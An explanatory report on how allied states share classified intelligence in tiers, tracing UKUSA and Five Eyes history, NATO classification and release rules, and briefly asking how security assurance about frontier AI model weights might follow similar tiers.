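# Graduated trust among allies, from the Five Eyes to NATO partners, and whether AI security assurance would follow it

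## How states decide who may see a secret

States that cooperate on defence and intelligence share their secrets unevenly. The United States shares the most with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Other NATO members receive less, countries that cooperate with NATO without belonging to it receive less still, and rivals receive almost nothing. A group of states that receive the same kinds of information on the same conditions is called a trust tier. Governments developed these tiers for military plans and intelligence reports. Similar questions have since come up about which countries may use the most capable AI models, and which would get to see evidence that the companies training those models can protect them from theft.

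### One report and three allies

Suppose an American intelligence agency writes a three-paragraph report on a rival navy's submarines in the Pacific. The first paragraph describes the submarines' movements over the past month, the second explains how the agency tracked them, and the third adds sightings that France shared with Washington in confidence. Australia receives the whole report, Japan receives only the first paragraph, and Portugal, a NATO ally since 1949, receives nothing.

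The example is hypothetical, but each outcome would be ordinary under American rules. Japan doesn't receive the middle paragraph because it would reveal a method of collection, or the last because nobody has asked France whether Japan may read it. Portugal doesn't receive the report because the United States gains nothing in particular by sending it one on Pacific submarines. The agency can make that decision without distrusting Portugal.

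Officials can divide a report so that parts of it can be shared more widely. The main American rules for intelligence are in *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a March 2013 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that became public in October 2015 (Aftergood, 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). Where feasible, agencies should put the parts they cannot share in a separate annex, mark each paragraph with its own restrictions, or use a "tearline", a line across the page with a version for wider release below it. NATO similarly advises its staff to put more sensitive material in appendices so that the main text can circulate more widely under lighter security.

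The directive also distinguishes "disclosure", which means showing or telling a foreign official something without leaving a copy, from "release", which means handing over a copy to keep. Japanese officers could therefore hear the middle paragraph read out in a meeting without receiving a copy. If the agency refuses altogether, it has to give its reasons in writing, and the office that made the request may propose alternative wording. Much of the sharing between allies presumably depends on this sort of editing.

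### How much harm, and which readers

A classification level reflects how much harm an official thinks disclosure could cause. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies), sets the American levels. An official marks information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower.

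These standards are loose. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper calls most classification decisions subjective. She notes that the Central Intelligence Agency may overrule the State Department after it approves a document for declassification. She wants Congress to have the phrase "damage to the national security" strictly defined.

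A document's classification level reflects the harm its disclosure could cause, but the level alone does not determine who may read it. Under the order, an American official who wants to read a Secret document needs a favourable decision on eligibility (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know is a finding that the person requires the specific information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. Because of this requirement, a person with a Top Secret clearance cannot browse everything marked Top Secret.

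The United States decides separately whether to share secrets with foreign states. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the companion to the directive on disclosure, requires that sharing fit American foreign policy and bring an identifiable benefit, such as information of similar worth in return, support for an alliance, or help to American intelligence work. Under the directive, sharing should also be "for a specific purpose and generally limited in duration", which roughly applies the need-to-know principle to a whole government.

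The labels on a document reflect the split between classification and release. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 710*, the directive behind the marking system, lists classification and release authorisations as different kinds of marking. A Defense Security Service training leaflet, *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls*, includes sample markings for a Secret paragraph that Japan may read and a Top Secret page that Egypt and Israel may read. Both samples use REL TO, which lists the states that may receive the information. Its opposite, NOFORN, excludes all foreign readers. The samples teach format and are not evidence of what Egypt or Israel receives, but they show that a higher classification can go with a longer list of foreign readers.

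A secret's classification level still affects which states may see it. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) allows the levels and categories of information that officials may disclose to vary from one country to the next. When American officials meet with several foreign delegations, they must keep to the highest level that every state present may receive. Information above a state's permitted level can't be disclosed to it, but even when the level is permitted, someone still has to decide that the state should have that particular information.

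### What the receiving state has to promise

France's sightings in the last paragraph fall under originator control, the rule that whoever produced information decides who else may receive it. Officials often call it the third-party rule, though American signals intelligence agencies also use "third party" for a class of partner states. The American criteria forbid releasing intelligence from another government without that government's consent. Under CAPCO's *Authorized Classification and Control Markings Register* (2008), a coordinating office's list of approved markings for the US intelligence agencies, even returning French information to France requires approval from the responsible American agency.

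Inside the US government the rule is looser. Under the 2009 order, one agency may pass another's classified information to a third without the originator's permission if the recipients qualify for access, unless the originator has marked the document to require it. A disclosure officer in an agency other than the originator may also release intelligence abroad if it was created since 28 June 2010 and has no restrictive marking. Originator control is strictest between states, which have no common superior to appeal to if a recipient breaks it.

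Before releasing anything, American officials have to judge whether the recipient will give it adequate protection. The criteria spell this out as confidence on several points:

- The recipient will not pass the intelligence to any other government or party without the originating agency's approval.
- It has both the ability and the intention to guard the intelligence about as well as the United States does.
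- It will keep to the stated purpose unless the originating agency agrees to another, and is unlikely to use the intelligence unlawfully or against American interests.

Part of that confidence comes from security agreements, which bind states or organisations to protect each other's classified information to a stated standard. The Department of Defense's 1992 directive required such terms in any international agreement that involves disclosing classified military information, though officials could meet the requirement by citing a general security agreement already in force. The obligation runs both ways, because under the 2009 order American agencies must protect foreign information at least as well as the government that supplied it requires.

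American teams survey other governments' security programmes, and officials may also draw on counterintelligence assessments or the views of the local US embassy. The surveys mean that even close allies do not rely on signed agreements alone, though it is hard to judge from the published rules how deep they go.

A security assurance is a promise, certificate or body of evidence that one state uses to satisfy another that something in its jurisdiction is well guarded. Defence officials use the term more narrowly. The 1992 directive requires a foreign government to vouch for each individual before that person sees American military information. An assurance supports the claim that a person, building or company meets the standard set by a security agreement.

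States may relax all these conditions under pressure. Officials may share intelligence with a state whose safeguards are probably inadequate if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. In actual or imminent hostilities, an American commander may disclose military information up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the fighting, and report the disclosure afterwards.

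Meeting the conditions does not entitle a state to receive secrets, because a security agreement covers only how a government must guard what it is given. The 2009 order creates no rights enforceable against the United States in court. Harper points out that executive orders govern almost all American classification outside nuclear weapons information, which leaves presidents wide freedom to change the terms. The Department of Defense required officials to get authorisation before even making a proposal that might lead to disclosure, so that foreign governments would not form a false impression of what they might receive.

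### Nested tiers, and the lists that break them

People often picture all this as a set of rings, and the picture has an exact form. Let T₁ be the Five Eyes. Let T₂ be the Five Eyes plus every other NATO member, and T₃ all of those plus the countries that cooperate with NATO from outside. Each set lies inside the next:

T₁ ⊂ T₂ ⊂ T₃

Suppose officials release each report to exactly one of these sets. A Five Eyes state reads the reports for T₁, T₂ and T₃. A NATO member outside the Five Eyes reads those for T₂ and T₃, and a partner country outside both groups reads only those for T₃. These tiers are nested, because each inner group receives everything the next group out receives, and more.

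Whether real release lists nest can be checked in principle by comparing every pair of lists to see whether one contains the other. Two reports are enough to break the nesting if neither one's list contains the other's. An equivalent check is whether, for every pair of states, one has received everything the other received.

Allies cannot always be ranked by which secrets they may see. If one report is released only to the United States and Japan, and another to the Five Eyes, Japan can read only the first and the United Kingdom only the second. Ranking either country above the other would not predict which reports each has read. The same would be true of Japan and Portugal if the agency then released a report on submarines near the Azores to Lisbon but not to Tokyo.

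Nesting also severely limits which release lists a system can use. With ten foreign states, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible lists, counting the one with no foreign readers, but a nested system can use at most eleven of them.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how often real lists break the nesting, because most of the lists are on documents they cannot see. But the American criteria make breaks almost unavoidable. Sharing has to serve a particular purpose, and that purpose depends more on geography and current operations than on how close the ally is. A source country may consent to sharing with one ally but not another. Agencies also generally may not give a state intelligence about itself without special approval from the Director of National Intelligence, unless the state helped produce the intelligence, consented to it or asked for it. A report on political trouble in a close ally may therefore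 reach some of that ally's neighbours but not the ally itself.

A state's tier still indicates fairly well how much it usually receives, and up to what level, but is a poor guide to who has read a given document.

### Information, use and evidence

The tiers described so far govern who may see information. A tier can also govern who may use a capability, or who receives evidence that another state guards something well. Each of these tiers may have different members.

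Under the 1992 directive, a country that buys classified American equipment may receive the information it needs to operate and maintain that equipment. Officials may share manufacturing data only as needed to produce an item already approved for that country. A foreign military may also test equipment without taking it home, normally at an American installation or under other strict American control. The foreign country does not learn from any of these arrangements how well the United States guards the designs it keeps.

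The same division applies to AI models. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. In mid-2026, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of such models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. A foreign government has reason to care whether the weights are secure even if it never uses the model, because a thief could use a model that is good at breaking into computers to attack any country's hospitals or power grid.

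According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the White House issued an executive order in June 2026 after new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, far outpaced humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to such models and work with it to choose "trusted partners" that may also use them before general release. One of its stated aims, quoted by Lawfare, is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

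Early access gives a partner permission to use a capability but little information. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the tests for deciding which models fall under the scheme are classified, so even many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know what the tests measure. A trusted partner could use a model for weeks without seeing those tests. It could also fail to learn whether the developer's weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, since using a model reveals very little about how the weights are protected.

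Assurance about weights would also reverse the roles in military sharing, where the state that wants a secret gives assurance to the state that owns it. A government worried about stolen weights wants the developer, or the developer's home government, to convince it that nobody else can take them, but it is not asking to hold them itself.

The evidence may be sensitive, because a detailed account of a developer's defences would help an attacker plan. The 2009 order allows American officials to classify information about the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations that bear on national security, but only if the government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government. The order would not normally cover a company's private audit, which the company could show to anyone its contracts and other laws allow. It could cover a US intelligence agency's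 assessment of the same company. If officials classified that assessment, they would have to decide country by country who may read it.

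## The Five Eyes and the partners around them, from 1943

The Five Eyes began as an arrangement for sharing signals intelligence, which agencies get by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The five countries still share it more freely than any other kind of intelligence. The two largest agencies involved are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain.

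### From wartime codebreaking to the agreement of 1946

During the Second World War, British and American codebreakers cooperated under several separate agreements. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, an official collection of declassified papers, includes one of 10 June 1943 between the British codebreaking agency and the US War Department. The agreement covered "special intelligence", the wartime name for what the Allies learned from the enemy's most important ciphers. E-International Relations dates it to 17 May, which may be when officials settled its terms. Another agreement, of 23 June, covered British cooperation with the US Army more broadly. The US Navy had its own arrangements, and in 1944 the two countries made further agreements on German and Japanese codes.

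On 12 September 1945, ten days after Japan's formal surrender, President Truman authorised his secretaries of war and the navy to continue the collaboration, and to extend, change or end it as American interests required. A draft of 1 November, which NSA later declassified, already had the main exchange clause in nearly its final form. Lieutenant General Hoyt Vandenberg and Colonel Patrick Marr-Johnson signed the finished agreement on 5 March 1946, according to *From 9-Eyes to 14-Eyes* (2019), a post on the signals intelligence blog Electrospaces. They signed for the boards that oversaw the work in each country. Officials first called the agreement BRUSA and later UKUSA.

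### What the two sides promised each other

The two sides agreed to exchange the products of six operations on foreign communications. A court filing in the archive of GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, quotes the list from the 1946 text. In plainer words, the operations are:

- intercepting messages
- acquiring the documents and equipment that others use to communicate
- traffic analysis, the study of who sends messages to whom, when and how
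- cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers
- decrypting and translating messages
- finding out how others organise their communications

Exchange is unrestricted unless the two sides agree to an exception. If an American station picked up a coded Soviet naval message in 1950, Britain was entitled to the intercept, the results of any work on the code, and any translation.

Either side may ask for exceptions. It needs the other's agreement to withhold a product, such as a translated message, but to withhold a method or technique it only has to notify the other and describe it well enough to convey its significance. GCHQ might therefore never learn how a new American codebreaking technique worked, but it was supposed to know that NSA was withholding one. These terms are in the revised text, NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed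 Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, call its main body nearly identical to the 1946 version.

Except in cases covered in an appendix, the agreement also bars each side from working with an outside state on communications intelligence until the other agrees, and it requires that side to make the results available to its partner. This goes further than originator control, which gives a state a say only over information it produced. Britain, for example, gained a say over American dealings with France even if they involved no British information. The duty to share results also helps to keep the tiers nested, because Britain was entitled to whatever the United States obtained from France.

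These are unusually broad commitments for intelligence agencies. Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* contrasts signals intelligence, where cooperation has to be nearly all-or-nothing, with human spying, where agencies work alone unless they agree on a joint operation. Signals agencies probably cooperate this closely in part because no country has listening stations everywhere, and codebreakers do better with more intercepts. But either side may end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

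### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

Canada had hoped to sign the 1946 agreement but didn't, and neither did Australia or New Zealand. The text treats Commonwealth countries as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Britain was to keep the United States informed about its arrangements with them. The United States could make arrangements with Commonwealth agencies other than Canada's only through Britain or with its prior approval. For arrangements with Canada, it had only to get Britain's views first.

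Accounts differ on when Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined because they joined in stages. Filer (2019) reports in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*, partly from official New Zealand papers, that Britain and the United States had recognised all three as "collaborating Dominions" by July 1948. Canada and the United States then made a separate agreement, which Electrospaces says they presumably signed in 1949. New Zealand signed revised terms in January 1956 and Australia in May. In a 2010 public announcement, the NSA gave the dates as 1948 for Canada and 1956 for the other two.

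The terms were stricter than those between the United States and Britain. Before they received anything, all three countries had to give formal assurances that they would follow the agreement's rules on security and outside states. They also had to accept a common set of handling regulations without reservation, and continued British collaboration depended on whether they followed those regulations.

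Even then, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not receive everything. The United States and Britain agreed that, unless they arranged otherwise, they would pass technical material to the three only if the director of NSA or GCHQ judged it relevant to their tasks. Neither would pass on the other's material without consent. NSA and the signals centre in Melbourne, which Australia ran with British and New Zealand staff, were to exchange material fully on agreed tasks, but each could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. NSA had no such right to withhold material from GCHQ, so the United States and Britain formed a smaller tier within the Five Eyes.

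New Zealand was the most junior member. According to Filer, a 1954 technical report described the country's one intercept station as being of marginal value to the five-nation effort because its old equipment couldn't reach the main targets. For three decades New Zealand's communications with American agencies went through Australia and Britain. The US Director of Central Intelligence approved direct relations between NSA and New Zealand's agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), only in 1980. According to a leaked document cited by Electrospaces, the five countries moved from separate bilateral relationships to a "group (5-EYES) partnership" in 1993, with a coordinating body following in 1998.

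### The revision of 1955–56 and the later papers

The main text of the agreement hardly changed in 1955, although NSA (2021) has described the new version as an updated and expanded BRUSA. According to a British cover note of October 1956, which calls the new papers "informally agreed", the negotiators chose to amend the old agreement and keep changes to a minimum. They reworded the opening to commit the two countries as a whole instead of only the two boards, and they made the policy appendices an integral part of the agreement. They left technical matters to the directors of NSA and GCHQ, who could settle them by exchanging letters and signals. They also made a small change to the 1946 ban on revealing the agreement to "any third party whatever" (quoted in National Security UK, 2010, a blog), so that the two sides could agree to reveal it.

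A revised appendix describes everyday exchange in more detail. Each side would continue to supply all its raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", subject to the exceptions in the main text. It would also keep the other informed of its activities, priorities and facilities, including those it was still planning.

This text was still the most recent public version of the agreement when Privacy International, a British campaign group, and a clinic at Yale Law School sued for more records in July 2017. According to Kim and Perlin, who worked on the case, the released records include an internal review from December 1985 in which NSA reported that the basic agreement was unchanged apart from a few proper nouns. NSA also described a heavy flow of raw intercepts, analysis and reports between the two agencies, and noted that GCHQ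 had direct access to NSA computer systems. Much of the division of labour rested on personal contact, with no written agreement.

In 1993 NSA's operations staff tried to establish what the agency shared with Britain. They concluded that a full list would take too many working hours, so they proposed listing what it did not share. This is probably the best evidence in the released papers that unrestricted exchange was the default in practice, since the list of exceptions was shorter. A background paper for President Clinton in 1997 confirmed that exchange was still unrestricted outside excluded areas, such as information marked for Americans only.

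The 1985 and 1997 papers describe exclusion as something either side can request. Neither repeats the 1955 text's requirement that the other side agree before a product is excluded. The omission may be shorthand, or the requirement may have been relaxed in practice.

The released papers also show signs of friction. In an undated assessment, which Electrospaces places before 2000, an NSA liaison officer complained about "integrees", staff from one agency who work inside the other under its direction. GCHQ had lobbied to put one in an NSA post, but NSA refused because the post would have exposed "certain sensitive operations we do not share". The officer also worried that integrees were lobbying for GCHQ and that NSA had no overall policy on the number of electronic links between the agencies. Electrospaces notes that the same officer said the relationship was of "inestimable value".

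More recent rules, from 2012 to 2016, concern access to databases. Under a 2015 directive, Five Eyes staff may use an NSA database only if everything in it is marked for release to their country, or if the system can block the rest. A 2016 policy bars them from American-only encryption keys and from certain materials that protect nuclear command systems. The government could not find most of the side agreements that its own papers refer to, so outsiders, and perhaps officials too, cannot say exactly how far the sharing goes.

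### Second parties, third parties and who gets spied on

NSA calls the other Five Eyes agencies second parties and its other foreign partners third parties. It has formal relationships with third-party agencies in more than 30 countries, according to Electrospaces. Second parties routinely receive raw intercepts, technical material and reports, though a 2012 NSA directive limits this sharing to "mutual targets", which allows either side to keep a target to itself. What each third party receives depends on what it supplies.

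The trade may involve equipment as well as information. A declassified American board paper, from which NSA has removed the partner's name, describes supplying interception equipment to a third party, mostly on loan. American officials thought they could negotiate this without the British board's approval if they consulted GCHQ on the technical problems before the arrangement began.

The NSA can target a third party even while that country cooperates with it. In 2013 Der Spiegel quoted an NSA presentation that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked: "We can, and often do, target the signals of most 3rd party foreign partners". The article, on the Atlantic Council's website as *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe*, also quoted a Top Secret document stating that the NSA "does NOT target its 2nd party partners". Germany was a third party, and the article reported that the NSA saved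 data on about half a billion German communications connections each month.

The published 1955 text does not promise that second parties will be exempt from spying, although censors have removed some passages. When the 1946 agreement became public, Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described it as a deal not to spy on one another. The closest provision in the 1955 text is the definition of "foreign country," which excludes the United States and the Commonwealth. This leaves British and American government messages out of what the two sides agreed to exchange, but it does not bind either government to leave the other's messages alone.

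A later document weakens the exemption further. The Snowden Archive, an online catalogue of the leaked papers, describes NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005) as part of a draft directive with policies that would let the US and Britain each collect communications of the other's citizens unilaterally. The catalogue lists its marking as NOFORN, so even British officials were not supposed to read it. The draft does not prove that NSA adopted the policy or ever used it. Together, the evidence suggests that NSA does not normally target its second parties, but could change this policy or make exceptions to it.

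### The 14 Eyes, the 9 Eyes and other clubs

Some third parties receive much more intelligence than others because they belong to groups in which several countries share it with one another. The best known is SIGINT Seniors Europe, or the 14 Eyes, where the heads of the Five Eyes agencies and nine European ones coordinate how they share it. The group began in 1982 to monitor the Soviet Union more efficiently and had a shared database for military intelligence. It added a counter-terrorism group in the early 2000s.

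The Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition, or 9 Eyes, began in 2009 because NSA needed linguists and had little or no coverage of parts of the country. It lent trusted allies equipment that picked up mobile-phone metadata, which are records of calls but not their content. The allies fed these records directly into an NSA analysis system, and analysts from the nine countries worked side by side at a centre at Bagram, north of Kabul. In return, the allies received live access to data, help with languages and joint operations against insurgents.

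A third group, Maximator, has no Five Eyes members. Its five European members cooperate on signals intelligence and codebreaking. The alliance dates from 1976 and stayed secret until an academic article revealed it in April 2020 (Electrospaces, 2020; Schneier on Security, *Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France SIGINT Alliance*, 2020).

| Group | Members | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| SIGINT Seniors Europe (14 Eyes) | Five Eyes, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Since 1982 |
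| Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition (9 Eyes) | Five Eyes, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway; then Germany and Sweden (2010); then Belgium, Italy and Spain (by January 2013) | 2009 to at least the end of 2014 |
| Maximator | Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden (membership in 2020) | Founded in 1976 |

In 2009 the American-led groups formed rings by membership, with the Five Eyes inside the nine-member Afghan coalition and the coalition inside the fourteen-member SIGINT Seniors Europe. The nine received Afghan data that the other five members of SIGINT Seniors Europe did not. That distinction ended within about four years, once the coalition had taken in all fourteen. The coalition also existed for only one war. Denmark's membership gave it live data on Afghan phones but no claim to American intelligence on, say, China.

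Entry did not depend only on how much a country contributed. Polish troops in Afghanistan used the same type of equipment and collected about 71 million phone records in a month, more than the 62 million that Electrospaces gives for France. But Poland stayed outside the coalition, apparently because it was not already in SIGINT Seniors Europe. Sweden was in both groups, although it joined NATO only in 2024 and Poland had been a member since 1999. Some other third parties received information only up to Secret, no more than ordinary NATO members did, whereas the fourteen exchanged threat information at Top Secret.

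The groups no longer form rings once those outside this series are included. SIGINT Seniors also has a Pacific division, and according to The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018), the two divisions include at least 17 countries besides the United States. Thirteen of those are in the European division, so at least four must belong only to the Pacific one. Unless every European member is also in the Pacific division, neither division contains the other.

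Maximator is a clearer case, since its members share secrets without any of the Five Eyes taking part. The Economist's *To your good stealth* describes how the American Central Intelligence Agency and its German counterpart secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged encryption machines to friends and enemies. Germany gave its Maximator partners a capability by telling them about flaws in the machines, but did not explain how it knew of the flaws.

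Even the groups' names are ambiguous. Since 2008, "9-Eyes" had also referred to countries sharing classified information on a military test network, and those countries were not quite the same as the members of the Afghan coalition. For signals intelligence, the Five Eyes are an inner ring, though an uneven one. The groups around them seem to serve particular regions or wars, and membership in one is a poor guide to what a country receives in another.

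### New Zealand after the nuclear-ship ban

A member of the inner ring can lose access to some intelligence over a dispute with the United States that isn't about secrecy, as New Zealand did in 1985. A Labour government had taken office there in 1984 and barred ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. Early in 1985 it refused entry to the USS Buchanan, a destroyer, because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons. Within weeks, the United States cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared.

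Historians and officials disagree about how much intelligence New Zealand lost access to. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* says intelligence sharing ceased altogether, and a December 1985 newspaper report on Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, also says it was halted. NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, an official history, says Washington cut only "visible" intelligence ties. Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, from the country's official encyclopedia, says the GCSB continued to operate in the Five Eyes network.

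The accounts closest to the agency support the view that the cut was partial. Filer draws on a draft history by Colin Hanson, the GCSB's first director, who recalled that powerful people in Washington wanted to sever intelligence ties completely. NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, was among those who argued against damaging the five-nation arrangements. The United States still greatly reduced the intelligence New Zealand received. Filer also cites research by Alexandra Neems, whose sources told her that NSA asked Canada, Australia and Britain to remove American content from what they sent to Wellington. Those three could still pass on their own intelligence, so the cut worked through originator control. The GCSB also lost its place at a regional signals intelligence conference.

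In July 1986 Prime Minister David Lange told an interviewer that the United States had blocked intelligence reports but still passed on intelligence that directly concerned New Zealand's strategic position, according to Papers Past's *New military bans 'not expected'*. He said this followed measures the Americans had announced on 26 February 1985.

New Zealand kept supplying its partners. In 1985–86 its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages, including French, Soviet, Japanese, Argentine and United Nations traffic. The GCSB shared intercepts even when they had little to do with New Zealand. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, the GCSB asked NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain Paris telephone addresses. The government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai, partly to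 depend less on others.

According to Kim and Perlin, Lange later said that he and other ministers had been told so little that he learned only from a journalist's book that New Zealand was part of an integrated international network.

There is no clear date on which full access returned. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, traces the official thaw through a meeting of leaders in 2007, the Wellington Declaration of 2010 and a decision in 2012 to let New Zealand warships visit American bases again, but it gives no date for intelligence, and neither does Filer. Access probably recovered earlier and without an announcement. The banner on NSA's *The UKUSA SIGINT Relationship* (2006), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, allows for content up to Top Secret and lists New Zealand among the permitted readers.

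## NATO members, partner nations and the rules for release, 1949 to today

### What the members promise each other

The United States and Britain agreed in 1946 to exchange nearly all their signals intelligence. NATO, which has grown from 12 members in 1949 to 32 today, has a more limited arrangement. Its members' agreement on classified information, concluded in Brussels on 6 March 1997, requires them to protect the secrets they receive through NATO but doesn't require them to share any.

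The contract database Law Insider has the agreement in Finnish and English, from Finland's official treaty series. A member must keep the information's original classification, make every effort to safeguard the information, and use it only for purposes set out in the North Atlantic Treaty and in decisions made under that treaty. The member may not disclose it outside NATO without the originator's consent. These duties cover information that NATO produces or that a member submits to NATO, and national secrets that one member gives another for a NATO programme, project or contract. If France sends Spain a report on Mali for reasons unrelated to NATO, the report falls under whatever the two countries have agreed between themselves.

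Each member also needs a national security authority, an office responsible for protecting NATO's secrets in that country. All members have to meet common minimum standards, so that a document is about as safe in Lisbon as in Oslo.

These standards are older than the 1997 agreement. The North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, issued a security policy, C-M(55)15, in 1955 and revised it throughout the Cold War. Its replacement, C-M(2002)49, dates from 17 June 2002. The current revision, C-M(2002)49-REV1, was in place by November 2020, when NATO issued its *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) to support it. The directive was one result of a comprehensive policy review dating from December 2015.

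The policy sets the principles, and directives that bind every member fill in the detail. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012) defines four levels by the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do to the alliance:

- COSMIC TOP SECRET: exceptionally grave damage
- NATO SECRET: grave damage
- NATO CONFIDENTIAL: damage
- NATO RESTRICTED: harm to NATO's interests or effectiveness

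Each country may have up to two central registries for documents at the top level, COSMIC TOP SECRET, and the registries must count these documents at least once a year. Everyone who uses one signs a record that stays attached to it, and the registry keeps that record for ten years after destroying the document. For NATO SECRET, officials log what they receive and send, and make spot checks. Documents at the two lower levels don't normally go through a registry, and access to NATO RESTRICTED doesn't require a security clearance.

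Members also have to report leaks. If a NATO SECRET document goes missing outside a secure area, even briefly, officials must presume that its contents are compromised. They send a first report immediately to the NATO Office of Security and a final or progress report within 90 days, so that the originator can assess the damage. But a government may close a case without telling the office if everyone who could have seen the information already held a clearance and was known to be reliable, so originators probably don't hear about every lapse. The office also carries out inspections, which give members some evidence besides each other's assurances.

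### Smaller circles inside the alliance

NATO shares classified information on a need-to-know basis, so membership does not entitle a state to see all of it. Some information is also subject to special procedures.

The best-known category is ATOMAL, which covers American and British nuclear information. It rests on a separate 1964 agreement that lets the two governments give their allies atomic information for purposes such as defence planning and training. ATOMAL does not cover French nuclear information, although France is also a nuclear power and a NATO member. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* lists three versions of the marking: COSMIC TOP SECRET ATOMAL, NATO SECRET ATOMAL and NATO CONFIDENTIAL ATOMAL. Readers need a special briefing as well as a clearance, so a page marked NATO CONFIDENTIAL ATOMAL may have fewer readers than an ordinary NATO SECRET one.

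NATO has another set of special procedures for information from the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan of the Cold War. Both sets of procedures distinguish between people within a government as well as between states.

Joint equipment programmes can also limit sharing among NATO members. Suppose five members are developing a radar through a NATO programme office. Under *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015), the industrial part of NATO's security policy, giving the programme's classified information to a company in a sixth member state counts as a release and needs consent. If the office has limited contracts to the five countries, a contractor must get the office's permission before discussing work with a company in the sixth.

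### From the Cold War rules to a partner tier

NATO's Cold War policy was strict about information leaving the alliance. The 1972 edition of C-M(55)15 put conditions on giving non-members even unclassified NATO information. It also allowed a committee to clear a report for wider circulation, so that member governments could remove all NATO markings and pass it on under their own national classification. This was presumably meant for officials at home who had no access to NATO documents. The revised volume on industrial security, NATO (1974), had an annex headed "Communist Countries".

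Much of NATO's 1972 security policy would be familiar today. It already required officials to brief people on security procedures and the legal consequences of a leak before they saw COSMIC TOP SECRET information. Originator consent and national security authorities also remain. The largest change since then is in the standing arrangements for states outside the alliance, which had little place in a system designed to keep secrets from the Soviet bloc.

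NATO began working with its former adversaries while the old policy was still in force. On 20 December 1991 its members held a first joint council with nine central and eastern European countries. Partnership for Peace followed on 10 January 1994, and a wider forum, the Euro-Atlantic Partnership Council, on 30 May 1997, according to NATO. A country joined Partnership for Peace by signing a common framework document, and then agreed its own programme of cooperation with the alliance. Both former Warsaw Pact members and neutral countries such as Austria, Finland and Sweden joined. To receive classified information regularly, a partner also needed a security agreement with NATO.

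For some countries, that agreement was a step towards membership. Croatia promised to protect NATO's secrets about six years before it became an ally. Its national security authority, UVNS, lists a security agreement with NATO, published in the country's official gazette in 2003, and the act ratifying the North Atlantic Treaty in 2009.

Joint operations gave partners more access to NATO information. Soldiers from non-member states served under NATO command in Bosnia from 1995 and later in Kosovo and Afghanistan, and they needed orders, maps and warnings of attack to serve safely. By 2012, requests to share information already cleared for a mission, up to NATO SECRET, could go to the mission's commander instead of a committee in Brussels. A partner with troops in Kosovo could receive material that another partner with an identical security agreement but no troops there had no particular claim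 to.

The partner tier is therefore a collection of overlapping lists. The 2012 directive has sample markings for the whole Euro-Atlantic Partnership Council, for individual missions, and for Chile and Australia, neither of which belongs to Partnership for Peace. One sample limits a Partnership for Peace document to Sweden and Switzerland. Another is for information shared with Russia, which shows how far the alliance had moved since the 1974 annex. Like the American samples for Egypt and Israel, these samples only illustrate how to format a marking.

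### How a document reaches a non-member

Suppose Norway wants NATO to give Switzerland a NATO SECRET study on defending airports against drones. A committee under the North Atlantic Council wrote the study, drawing partly on a German paper. The steps below come from the 2012 directive. NATO has since revised the policy the directive falls under, so some details may have changed.

Norway sends its request to the committee's secretary, because the committee produced the study. Requests for papers issued by the Council go to the Council's secretariat, and requests for military papers go to the director of the International Military Staff. Norway has to identify the study, say whether Switzerland should get all of it or only part, and explain why.

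If the study belongs to a cooperative activity that the Council has approved and that includes Switzerland, Norway may ask for "generic release", a single approval that covers a subject or series of documents up to a stated level, including some not yet written. Otherwise, Norway has to ask for each document separately. Generic release comes closest to giving a partner regular access, though the committee can still limit the subject and the level.

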